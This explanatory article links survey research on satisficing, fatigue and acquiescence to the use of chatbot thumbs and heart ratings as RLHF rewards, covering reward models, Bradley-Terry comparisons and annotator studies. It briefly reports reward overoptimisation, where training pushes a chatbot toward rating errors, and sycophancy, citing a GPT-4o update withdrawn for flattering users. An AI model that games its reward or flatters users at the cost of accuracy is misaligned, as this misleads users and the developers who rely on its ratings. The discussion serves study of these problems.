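# Survey satisficing, response quality and user ratings as a reward signal for chatbots

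## Ratings as survey answers and as training rewards

A user rating is a mark that someone using a chatbot chooses to give a reply or a whole conversation, such as a thumbs up or down, a heart, or a number of stars. Developers collect these ratings to measure how well a product is doing. Some also use them to train the underlying model, so that later versions write more replies like the ones people rated highly. Survey researchers understand the measurement side well, having studied for decades how people answer when they are hurried, tired, polite or indifferent, and how far one can trust the totals.

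Machine-learning researchers have made little use of that work. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people give feedback to chatbots, observes that existing methods mostly treat feedback as labels attached to turns in a conversation and do not address why users so rarely give detailed feedback. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, did apply survey findings to the labelling of training data, including findings on satisficing (giving an answer that is good enough to get past the question). They found no study that measured such biases in this setting.

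When a user gives one of Claude's responses a thumbs-up, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may use it both to analyse how effective the service is and to train models.

In its analysis, the company treats her click as a survey answer. It counts the week's ratings, finds perhaps 8,200 thumbs up among 10,000, and reports 82 per cent approval. Leaving out her click would change that figure by less than 0.01 percentage points. The company can prepare the report without anyone looking at the letter.

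In training, her click becomes a label, stored in a data set with her request and the reply as one example of a reply that a person approved. Training on many such examples shifts the model towards whatever the approved replies have in common, which could be brevity, a warm opening sentence or a compliment on the writer's experience. One click again has a tiny effect, but the changed model also writes for people who never rated anything, and no one has determined which of those features the raters were approving.

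### From a click to a changed model

Ratings are usually turned into training rewards through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps, which are collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and training the chatbot to score well on that model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes all three steps for a live product, the Meta AI chatbot.

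Meta AI users can mark a reply with a heart by pressing and holding it. About 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages receive one.

The next step is to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts the mark. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. They took a small version of Meta's Llama 3 language model, replaced its output layer with one that produces a single score, and trained it to estimate the probability of a heart. A reward model is needed because reinforcement learning requires a score for each reply the chatbot tries out, and people are too slow, too expensive and too inconsistent with numbers to supply them all, as Kaufmann and colleagues explain. The idea predates today's chatbots. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017)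 describes a reward model fitted to 4,340 conversations that users of Amazon's Alexa had scored from 1 to 5, and warns that leaving out the unscored conversations had biased the model significantly.

Reinforcement learning then changes the chatbot itself. The chatbot writes several candidate replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Meta's team generated four candidates at a time and trained towards the best, over roughly 10,000 steps. They combined the heart score with scores for helpfulness and safety, which came from reward models trained on paid annotators' judgements. In its standard form the training maximises

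$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a reply and $r$ the reward model's score. The second term measures how far the trained model $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. Users play no part in this step. The reward model answers for them.

Some methods don't use a reward model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert mentions Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, an algorithm that trains a chatbot directly on single positive and negative marks. The marks still determine which replies become more likely.

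### Single marks and comparisons

A thumb or a heart is a judgement of one reply. Write $m=1$ if the reply received the mark and $m=0$ if it did not, and let $p$ be the probability that the reward model assigned to the mark. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy loss:

$$\ell = -\big[\,m \log p + (1-m)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

If a reply got a heart and the model had predicted a probability $p$ of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If it had predicted 0.2, the loss would be about 1.61, and training would adjust the model more strongly. Over many similar replies, the loss is lowest when $p$ equals the share that received a heart, so the fitted model in effect gives a survey estimate for each kind of reply.

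A training reward need not accurately measure how often users give hearts. Han and colleagues raised the share of hearts in their training data to 10 per cent, a hundred times the rate on the live service. In a survey, the same change would badly inflate the published result unless the pollster corrected for it. It does little harm to a reward, because it multiplies the odds of a heart by the same factor for every reply and so keeps the replies in the same order. Replies without a heart are a bigger problem, since a missing heart can mean dislike, indifference or a user who never presses anything.

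The other form of data is a comparison: a person sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one. Here the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s and which also serves to rank sports teams. It gives each reply a score and makes the chance of preferring reply 1 depend only on the gap:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

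With $y_w$ for the winning reply and $y_l$ for the losing one, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A lead of one point implies that about 73 per cent of people would choose the higher-scoring reply, whether the scores are 3 and 2 or 103 and 102. Comparisons between replies therefore leave the zero point undetermined. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set it by hand when training InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT.

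Raters can judge more consistently when they compare two replies than when they rate one, an advantage survey designers will recognise. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a person judging a single item has no reference point and must keep their own standard consistent. In a comparison, each reply is a reference point for the other. A rater's generosity or bad mood cancels out because it affects both replies, but a taste for flattery doesn't if only one reply is flattering. Chatbot products mostly collect ratings of single replies, though ChatGPT has at times shown users two replies and asked which they prefer.

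### Annotators and users

Much of the published work on RLHF relies on paid annotators. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, selected them with a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Even so, two annotators agreed on which reply was better only about 73 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

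Later projects added more checks. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 annotators to compare about 40,000 pairs of replies. Three to five people judged each pair independently and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. They could search the web but not consult a language model. The researchers then discarded outlying judgements and dropped any pair whose three closest judgements still differed widely.

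The woman with the cover letter has no guidelines on whether to rate accuracy, tone or speed. Nobody asks for her reasons, and no second person rates the same reply. But she knows what she wanted. Ouyang and colleagues concede that their annotators had to infer this from the prompt alone and could get it wrong. Han and colleagues' main argument for user ratings is that annotators apply priorities that researchers wrote down, and the public may have different ones.

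A simpler reason to train on users' ratings is that they are almost free. Lambert estimates that a small contract for annotators' comparisons costs around $500,000, and that developers buy millions of dollars' worth of such data that never reaches a final model. Users' ratings are also plentiful, even though each user rarely gives one. Meta's training set contained 100,000 hearts, which at the rate seen in live use corresponds to about 100 million replies. But Casper and colleagues warn that data collected for free from a product's users can be biased, or deliberately poisoned by people who want to corrupt the model. Paid annotators may be careless too, because payment by the item gives them a reason to hurry.

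There is also recent evidence that users notice faults that models miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), language models revised flawed replies with and without a comment on what was wrong. When the researchers planted the errors and simulated the comments, the larger model fixed 86 per cent without a comment and 96 per cent with one, while the smaller model went from 43 to 78 per cent. Comments from real conversations produced similar gains, from 70 to 89 per cent for the larger model and from 26 to 53 per cent for the smaller, though the automatic check behind those figures agreed only weakly with human judgement. The result does not transfer directly to thumbs ratings, which carry far less information than written comments.

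### Random and systematic error

A rating can be wrong in two ways, which a bathroom scale can illustrate. If the scale fluctuates, reading a kilo high one moment and a kilo low the next, it has random error. This error doesn't depend on who is being weighed, and the average of many readings comes close to the true weight. If the scale always reads two kilos high, it has systematic error, and averaging a thousand readings gives a very precise figure that is still two kilos too high.

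Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree, and validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. A scale whose readings vary each time the same person steps on it is unreliable, while one that always shows the same wrong weight is highly reliable but still inaccurate. Even a perfectly accurate scale has little validity as a measure of fitness.

Developers can check reliability fairly easily. Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They had already removed stray judgements and disputed pairs from the data, and strong agreement among annotators who follow the same guidelines does not prove that users would agree with them. Validity is harder to establish. Han and colleagues found that a rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on a user's first day went with 8 per cent higher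 odds that the user was still active in the second week. This supports using the heart as a sign that people will come back, but it is weak evidence that the replies were accurate.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that annotators' errors are, in survey terms, random. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the model's formula by assuming that each reply has a fixed true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias, and that the difference between an annotator's biases towards two replies follows the same distribution, centred on zero, for every pair of replies. If most annotators are biased towards confident wording, the assumption fails, and the fitted score includes that bias in the reply's value.

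### An average or an ordering

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank replies correctly, and that any distortion which preserves the ranking is harmless. The same distortion could still spoil a survey, just as a scale that always reads two kilos high would overstate a town's average weight but still identify its heaviest person. They contrast reward modeling with chatbot arenas, public sites where people vote between the replies of competing models. One arena had gathered 1.7 million votes on 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 comparisons per model, which is ample for giving each model a single score. A reply in a reward model's training data, however, typically appears in one comparison, and the reward model then has to score replies that nobody has compared.

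Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair of replies correctly and still make training extremely slow, if it gives nearly equal scores to the replies the chatbot is likely to write. A less accurate reward model that spreads those scores further apart can work better. The spread also depends on the chatbot, so a reward model that works well for one chatbot may work badly for another.

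Some errors barely affect an average but ruin a contest. Suppose a scale reads five kilos too high when someone stands at its front edge. If one person in a hundred stands there, the town's average is only 50 grams too high, which a health survey can ignore. But if there were a prize for the highest reading, everyone would soon stand at the front edge. Reinforcement learning similarly rewards a chatbot for each reply according to its score, so the chatbot shifts towards whatever raises the score, including errors in the ratings.

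That movement also makes the reward model less reliable. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how a reward model learns from the starting model's replies but then scores a changed model's replies, which look less and less like them. The score keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, stalls or falls, a problem known as overoptimisation. Their analysis shows that where the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, even unlimited ratings of the original replies may not lead training to the best model, so the pollster's usual remedy of asking more people may not solve the problem. Reweighting the old comparisons to match what the changed model was writing improved the trained models in tests on summaries and chatbot replies, which supports their explanation. Ratings from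 live users can help because they apply to whichever version is in service, but they arrive only after that version has reached users.

Survey findings about careless or polite answers apply differently to satisfaction reports and training rewards. In a report, such answers matter if they shift the average for the people it describes. In a reward, they matter if they make a worse reply score higher than a better one, and it also matters whether the ranking of replies holds as the model changes. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because it flattered users.

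## Satisficing and fatigue: how respondents save effort

A user may give a thumbs up after ten minutes of checking or after a glance at the opening line, and the developer sees the same rating either way. Survey researchers face this problem with every questionnaire. They start by breaking the process of answering into steps, which helps them see where people save effort.

### Four steps to an answer

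*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering an opinion question into four stages. The respondent works out what the question is about, recalls relevant beliefs and feelings, combines them into a judgement, and turns that judgement into one of the answers on offer. *The Psychology of Survey Response* (Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, 2000) uses the same four stages as its framework.

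Suppose a council asks residents how satisfied they are with the local buses. A careful respondent first decides which routes and what period the question covers. She recalls her journeys, including the smooth ones that are easy to forget. She then weighs the late buses against the low fare and decides whether a mostly good service counts as "satisfied" or "very satisfied". A hurried respondent remembers standing in the rain on Tuesday and ticks "dissatisfied". Both answers are sincere, but the hurried one mostly reflects a single day.

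### Krosnick's theory of satisficing

In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick argued that respondents often cut these steps short because surveys take a lot of thought and offer little in return. He called this satisficing, a word Herbert Simon had used in the 1950s for choosing a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025) summarise Krosnick's account in *Surely Shorter is Better?*. Satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder, and less likely as the respondent's ability and motivation rise.

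A question's difficulty depends on its wording and on how much the respondent has to remember and weigh up. Ability includes general skill and practice at thinking about the topic. Motivation depends partly on whether the topic matters to the respondent. *Satisficing*, an early paper on the idea, linked the behavior to topics of low personal importance.

In weak satisficing, a person thinks briefly and takes the first acceptable answer. In strong satisficing, the person answers without consulting an opinion. Krosnick predicted the following behaviours for each form.

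| Behaviour | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the first acceptable option | Weak | Choosing "cost" from a list of ten problems after reading three |
| Agreeing with whatever the question asserts | Weak | Accepting "the buses are reliable" and, a page later, "the buses are often late" |
| Endorsing the status quo | Strong | Answering that spending should stay as it is |
| Giving identical marks down a grid | Strong | Rating fares, drivers and timetables all 4 out of 5 |
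| Saying "don't know" | Strong | Claiming to have no view on a route one uses daily |
| Choosing at random | Strong | Ticking any box to reach the next page |

Any of these can also be an honest answer. Some people rate fares, drivers and timetables equally, and some have no view on the buses. Researchers therefore test the theory by checking whether these behaviours become more common when a task is harder or respondents are less able or willing to do it.

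### "No opinion" as an honest answer or an easy way out

Many questionnaires include a "no opinion" box so that people without an opinion need not invent one. Invented opinions are a reasonable concern. In a 1964 study cited in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers on several political issues bore little relation to the answers they gave months later. But if Krosnick is right, the box also lets people who do have an opinion avoid the effort of working it out.

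Krosnick and colleagues compared the two explanations in 2002, using nine experiments in three household surveys. Some respondents could choose "no opinion", while others answered the same question without that option. Respondents chose it more often if they had little schooling, answered in secret rather than aloud, or put little effort into answering. They also chose it more often on later questions.

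This pattern fits satisficing, although people with less schooling may also have fewer opinions on policy. The stronger evidence is that respondents who weren't offered a no-opinion option gave answers that were as consistent over time, and as responsive to a change in the question, as those of respondents who were. If the option had mainly removed people with no opinion to report, leaving it out should have added many guesses to the data.

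### Long questionnaires and falling motivation

In satisficing theory, fatigue matters mainly because it lowers motivation. A respondent's ability changes little in half an hour, but her willingness to think about the next question can fall a lot.

Galešić and Bošnjak published the best-known experiment on questionnaire length in 2009. It separates the effect of expecting a long questionnaire from the effect of having already answered many questions. They told respondents that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They also put its thematic blocks of questions in random order, so that each block came early for some respondents and late for others. Without the random order, dull questions at the end could also have explained poor answers there.

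According to Hanson and colleagues, 75 per cent of people started the survey when it was announced as 10 minutes long, 65 per cent at 20 minutes and 62 per cent at 30. Fewer people also finished as the stated length rose. Those who reached the later questions answered them faster, wrote less in open questions and gave more uniform marks in grids. Revilla and Hoehne (2020) add that respondents skipped more questions near the end. Krosnick's theory would predict the uniform marks and skipped questions. The faster answers are more ambiguous, since people may also speed up as they get used to a questionnaire's format.

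*Dropouts on the Web* (Galesic, 2006) shows this decline in more detail, using a related Croatian survey of 958 unemployed people. The survey had about 180 questions in 20 blocks, again in mostly random order, and its announced length was 10, 20 or 30 minutes. After the fifth block, the 10-minute group saw a message that the main part was over and that they could continue if they wished. The 20-minute group saw the same message after the twelfth block.

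| Announced length | Started | Quit before the end of their main part | Average time for those who answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 380 | 31.8% | 14.4 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 285 | 43.2% | 26.8 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 293 | 53.2% | 38.4 minutes |

Part of the difference arises because the longer groups had more to complete. About 30 per cent of all respondents had left after roughly ten minutes, and departures then slowed. More than a quarter of the 10-minute group went on to finish all 20 blocks, although they knew they could stop.

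After every block, respondents rated how interesting and how burdensome they found it. Those with above-median interest were about 40 per cent less likely to quit. Neither a prize draw nor early access to the results made a significant difference. Galesic proposed that respondents continually weigh the wish to carry on against the wish to stop, and that their answers get worse before they leave. Consistent with this, people answered 89 per cent of the items in the block just before they quit, compared with 94 per cent in their other blocks, and their answers to open questions averaged 49 characters instead of 95.

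Motivation could also recover. When people found a block interesting and not too burdensome, they skipped fewer questions and wrote more in the next one. Galesic also compared answers to 173 closed questions and found that people who quit answered much the same as those who finished. In the two shorter versions, the groups differed on about 5 per cent of the questions, as chance would produce. Fatigue made answers to this survey less detailed but did not shift the results.

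### A longer survey that did no harm

Hanson and colleagues expected more satisficing in a longer questionnaire but did not find it. In 2021 they invited 4,000 randomly chosen households in Austria to take a survey. Half received the full European Social Survey, which had 274 questions and was announced as taking 50 minutes. The other half received a version with 182 questions, announced as taking 35 minutes. The response rate was 38 per cent for the shorter version and 34 per cent for the longer one.

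The researchers then compared answers to the 121 questions that appeared in both versions. Respondents skipped an average of 3.2 of these questions in the shorter version and 3.4 in the longer one, a difference well within chance. The final section, where fatigue should have been greatest, included 21 questions about personal values, and people's answers to them were equally varied in both versions. Two statements about gay people should draw opposite answers, and they did so about equally strongly in both versions.

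Several features of the Austrian study may explain why its results differ from the Croatian ones. Every household received €5 in cash with the first letter and the promise of a €10 or €25 voucher, and the letters came from a research institute. The Croatian survey recruited volunteers through web advertisements. Both Austrian versions were also long, so the comparison would have missed any decline that was complete by the thirty-fifth minute. Even so, the result makes it hard to assume that every extra question adds a fixed amount of fatigue.

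The evidence on stated survey length is mixed too. *Do shorter stated survey length and inclusion of a QR code* cites data from more than 25,000 SurveyMonkey surveys, where response rates were about 90 per cent for surveys with ten questions and 80 per cent for those with 55. These were not experiments, and people who write long surveys may differ from people who write short ones. The same paper cites a 2014 study that found no effect of stated length.

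### The same shortcuts in data labelling

People who label data for AI answer the same kind of question hundreds of times, so we would expect them to save effort too. *Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022) looked for this among 73 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker read short Wikipedia passages and wrote a difficult multiple-choice question about each one. The researchers collected 1,225 questions and logged the time spent and every keystroke.

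They then scored each worker on signs of low effort, such as working quickly, typing little, copying phrases from the passage or writing the correct answer as the first option. To check the scores, they gave 49 of the workers puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Workers who took more shortcuts tended to do worse on the puzzles.

Models trained on questions from workers who took shortcuts were less accurate. The researchers trained a model on questions from the third of workers who had spent the least time, and it answered 84.3 per cent of everyone else's questions correctly. With the same amount of training data from randomly chosen workers, the figure was 87.4 per cent. When the researchers selected workers by a combined measure of shortcuts instead, the figures were 83.4 and 86.9 per cent. Hurried workers probably wrote questions with regularities that the model learned but that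 did not hold in other workers' questions.

Malaviya and colleagues also tested two predictions that follow from Krosnick's theory, and neither held. Workers took no more shortcuts on passages that should have been harder, because they were longer or had fewer names to ask about, and they took no more as they worked through their passages. The test of fatigue was weak, because the researchers had asked workers to do no more than eight batches of four passages. The result on difficulty counts more against the theory, although passage length is only a rough measure of how hard it is to write a question.

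In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) varied the screen layout while keeping the task the same. They recruited 917 annotators at a fixed hourly wage and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts. Each annotator judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language, and every layout covered the same 3,000 tweets.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
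|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen took the fewest clicks and produced the fewest labels of either kind, which fits the idea that people tick one box and move on. Annotators who went through the whole batch twice applied each label less often when it came in the second pass. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may explain why models scored differently on the data from these two layouts, but they did not measure it. A model trained on the single-screen labels was slightly worse at recognising offensive language. It scored 77.2 per cent on a measure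 that gives equal weight to offensive and harmless tweets, while the models trained on the other layouts scored between 79.2 and 80.2 per cent.

### Later evidence on tired annotators

More recent work has followed annotators over weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) recorded the time of every label that three students gave to about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students labelled each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last.

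Some of the students' labelling looks like satisficing. Two of them increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, particularly from the fifth batch onwards, when agreement dropped most sharply. The students also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet during training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But they sped up mostly early on, while agreement was still high, and they agreed no less on tweets they had labelled quickly, so discarding the fastest labels would have helped little.

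The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest the university calendar as the explanation, since the later batches coincided with tests and deadlines and the students spread them over more days. This could still be a loss of motivation in Krosnick's sense, with coursework competing for attention. However, any tiredness would also have been greatest in the later batches, so the data cannot separate it from scheduling. Students who worked at the same time may also have been sitting together, which could have raised their agreement.

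Raters do not always drift as they work. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing habits in research papers, two annotators each unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. One gave the same label 61 times and the other 67. The few changes to or from the label "annoying" showed no clear direction. One annotator used that label more in a second batch, on a different day, but the rate was steady within each batch. Because the items came in random order, any drift would have affected all the groups of papers alike, leaving comparisons between them largely sound. Chatbot ratings lack this protection because users see replies in the order of their own conversations.

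Labels can also shift without any loss of effort. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next one seemed less subjective than it otherwise would have. Closer attention would not necessarily remove this effect, because people judge each text partly by comparing it with earlier ones.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit the preference labels used to train chatbots for changes in the rater's state during the work, and considers how a reward model might pass on the resulting distortions. Ghafouri and colleagues measured annotators' inconsistency in two existing data sets, including PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot replies. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority judgement of whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6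 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale.

If the inconsistent answers had contained only random error around each person's true view, removing them should have changed the averages much less. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased in particular directions. Some of the change may also have come from removing people who chose at random on the 100-point scale, which pulls every average towards the middle. Inconsistent annotators may also hold different opinions from the rest, in which case the filter removes those opinions as well as careless answers.

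### Effort in a chatbot rating

Rating a chatbot can take far more effort in the first three of the four steps than in the last. Suppose a user asks why a database query is slow and receives 900 words of explanation with a rewritten query. A thumbs button comes with no explicit question, so she first has to decide what she is rating, then keep the long explanation in mind. To judge it properly, she would have to run the new query, time it and check that it still returns the right rows. The button makes only the last step easier, since reporting her judgement takes one click.

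All three of Krosnick's conditions favour satisficing here. The task is hard, and the user may be unable to check the diagnosis, which is perhaps why she asked. She may care a lot about the query, but she gains no more from rating the answer carefully than from rating it carelessly.

She can judge with little effort whether the reply sounds confident, is neatly laid out and mentions her own table names. If she gives a thumbs up on that basis, she is satisficing weakly, because her rating reflects a real but quick impression. This matters more for training than a random click would, since a model can learn to produce the features that make a good quick impression.

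Other ratings take far less effort. A user who asked for a shorter email can see at once whether she got one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better than another, and see more risk in abstract or value-laden judgements. They also observe that a routine greeting gives a rater almost nothing to have a preference about. On Krosnick's theory, ratings should be most dependable for short replies whose success is obvious, and least dependable for long technical ones. However, passage length did not predict shortcuts in *Cascading Biases*, which is a reason to test this before relying on it.

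Someone filling in a questionnaire often has to give some answer to reach the next page, while a chatbot user can ignore the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People with no opinion will usually ignore them, so random clicks and blanket answers should be less common than in a long survey. A pop-up that covers the conversation until the user responds again pressures people to answer, and any answer will clear it. Asking users to choose between two replies gives them more to read. If each reply is 900 words, they have to read 1,800, and they may choose the first reply that looks acceptable.

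### Repeated requests for ratings

Fatigue within a questionnaire builds up over minutes after a person has agreed to take part, so it has no time to develop when a chatbot asks for a single rating. But the same user may see that request several times a week for a year, and each time she decides again whether to respond and how much thought to give it. Survey researchers have long treated repeated requests as a separate burden. Hanson and colleagues cite Norman Bradburn's 1977 list of burdens: the length of an interview, the effort it takes, how often researchers interview the same person, and the stress involved.

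Shortening each request may not help much if people receive more of them. Hanson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Peytchev and colleagues split a 30-minute questionnaire into two 15-minute parts that people completed separately. The single long version had a higher response rate than the two parts combined. Each request gives people another chance to refuse, which matters for a product that replaces an occasional survey with frequent one-click prompts. A thumbs button under every reply avoids these requests, although users may stop noticing it.

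The experiments on questionnaires and labelling do not measure how chatbot users' ratings change as requests accumulate, and neither does the published share of Meta AI messages that receive a heart. That share is an average over all users, so it could be the same whether each person pressed the heart at a steady rate or new users pressed it often and soon stopped. A developer could measure the change by randomly assigning some users to see rating requests often and others to see them rarely, then following both groups for several months. It would need to record whether people still respond and whether their ratings still predict something independent, such as a complaint in the next message. The response rate alone could be misleading, because the users who keep answering might be the most careful ones, or those who have learned that a quick thumbs up dismisses the request.

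## Agreement bias, politeness and personal use of the scale

Users who are not tired or rushed may still rate a reply higher than it deserves. They may tend to say yes to questions, feel rude giving a low rating, or rate generously on every scale. Each of these tendencies raises ratings, but they do not all distort the reward in the same way.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

Acquiescence is a respondent's tendency to agree or say yes regardless of what the question says. Researchers cannot detect it from a single answer, because someone who agrees that the buses are reliable may well believe it. They therefore use a statement and its opposite, such as "I enjoy socializing" and "I don't enjoy socializing", and either give both to the same people or give each to a different random half of the sample.

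Krosnick's 1999 review, *Survey Research*, pools the results of many tests of agreement bias. Across seven studies, an average of 22 per cent of people agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10 per cent disagreed with both. Across ten studies, 52 per cent agreed with a statement but 42 per cent disagreed with its opposite; these figures should match if wording made no difference. Krosnick puts the average effect at about 10 per cent. Even when people are given no question and asked to guess which answers an experimenter has in mind, they guess "agree" much more often than "disagree".

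Psychologists have mostly attributed agreement bias to personality, since some people are agreeable in all their dealings. Sociologists have attributed it to deference, where respondents who see the interviewer as a social superior go along with what the interviewer seems to believe. Krosnick explains it by satisficing. People usually start by looking for reasons to agree, so a respondent who soon stops thinking never gets to the reasons to disagree. A respondent who doesn't think about the statement at all may agree because it is polite.

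The evidence favours satisficing as the explanation for acquiescence, though Krosnick was reviewing his own theory. Acquiescence is more common among people with weaker cognitive skills, on difficult questions and when respondents are tired. Its links with personality are weak, and as many studies have found no effect of social status as have found one. But satisficing theory also predicts more acquiescence among people who care little about the topic, and Krosnick acknowledges that the studies do not show this.

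### Asking about the thing itself

Survey designers can replace agree/disagree statements with direct questions. Instead of asking how far people agree that their health is excellent, they can ask people to rate their health from "excellent" to "bad". Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, call the second kind of question item-specific. It spares respondents the step of turning a judgement about their health into a degree of agreement. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because even a person who is always happy could reasonably disagree with "I am generally a happy person".

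Saris and colleagues compared the formats in four experiments within the European Social Survey. Respondents answered questions on the same topic twice, about an hour apart, and random groups received different formats. This design let the researchers separate what people thought from how they used the scale. For an answer $Y$, they wrote

$$Y = hT + e, \qquad T = vF + mM$$

where $F$ is the person's opinion, $M$ is the effect of the question format on that person, and $e$ is random error. $T$ is the part of the answer that would recur if the same question came again. With the variables standardised, $h^2$ is the reliability of the answers and $v^2$ their validity. Multiplying the two gives a measure of quality, the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences in opinion. The table gives the range of average quality across the questions and scales in each experiment.

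| Subject | Countries | Agree/disagree or true/not true | Item-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients | 14 | 0.18–0.48 | 0.21–0.76 |
| The respondent's own job | 10 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.76–0.82 |
| How many immigrants to admit | 23 | 0.44–0.51 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.21–0.47 | 0.76–0.81 |

The only very low item-specific figure, 0.21, came from a question about how often doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. Saris and colleagues suspect that respondents did not know the answer. A better question format would not fix that, which also limits how much rewording can improve ratings of replies that users cannot check.

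In both immigration experiments, the agree/disagree questions were of lower quality mainly because they had lower validity, meaning that people differed in how they used the agreement scale. Some may have tended to agree regardless of the question (acquiescence), while others may have used "strongly agree" to show how certain they were rather than how extreme their opinion was. The researchers could not separate these explanations, so their results are stronger evidence against the format than for any particular cause.

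Two common remedies also did not work well. Mixing positive and negative statements is meant to cancel out the bias, but in the experiment on doctors, statements with "rarely" produced worse data than statements with "usually". Mixing also puts people who agree with everything in the middle of the scale, where they may not belong. The other remedy is to offer more answer options, but in the last experiment, agree/disagree questions with five options did better than those with seven or eleven. The American National Election Study has since adopted item-specific answers, as Lelkes and Weiss (2015) note in *Much ado about acquiescence*.

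### Is a thumbs-up a kind of agreement?

A thumbs-up button doesn't present a claim for the user to accept or reject, so acquiescence in the strict sense may not apply to it. It could apply to a "Was this helpful?" prompt with yes and no options, since Krosnick reports about as much acquiescence in yes/no questions as in agree/disagree ones. The habit is less consistent with yes/no questions, however, as people who often say yes in one set are only slightly more likely than others to do so in another.

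A developer could measure agreement bias by showing a random half of users "Was this helpful?" and the other half "Was this unhelpful?". If 75 per cent answered yes to the first and 65 per cent answered no to the second, the ten-point gap would suggest agreement bias, provided that similar people responded to both. The developer could instead use an item-specific question, such as "How much of your problem did this solve?", with "none", "some" and "all" as answers.

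Agreement bias can change how replies rank because it is unlikely to raise all their ratings equally. People acquiesce more when a question is hard, so they may be more likely to agree that a reply was good when they can't judge it than when its success or failure is obvious. Training on those answers would then favour replies that are hard to check.

Acquiescence, a user's habit of saying yes, is easily confused with sycophancy, in which the model agrees with or flatters the user at the cost of accuracy. A user without this habit may still reward a flattering reply because she enjoyed it, and other researchers have tested this possibility directly. Rewording the question could reduce acquiescence but leave users' enjoyment of flattery unchanged.

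Simulating users with language models would be a cheap way to test different prompts, but the models do not seem to share the human bias towards agreeing. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts, either as a choice between two labels or as a yes/no question. In English, the yes/no format raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model. Four of the five also answered "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then meant agreement. The German and Polish results had no clear pattern.

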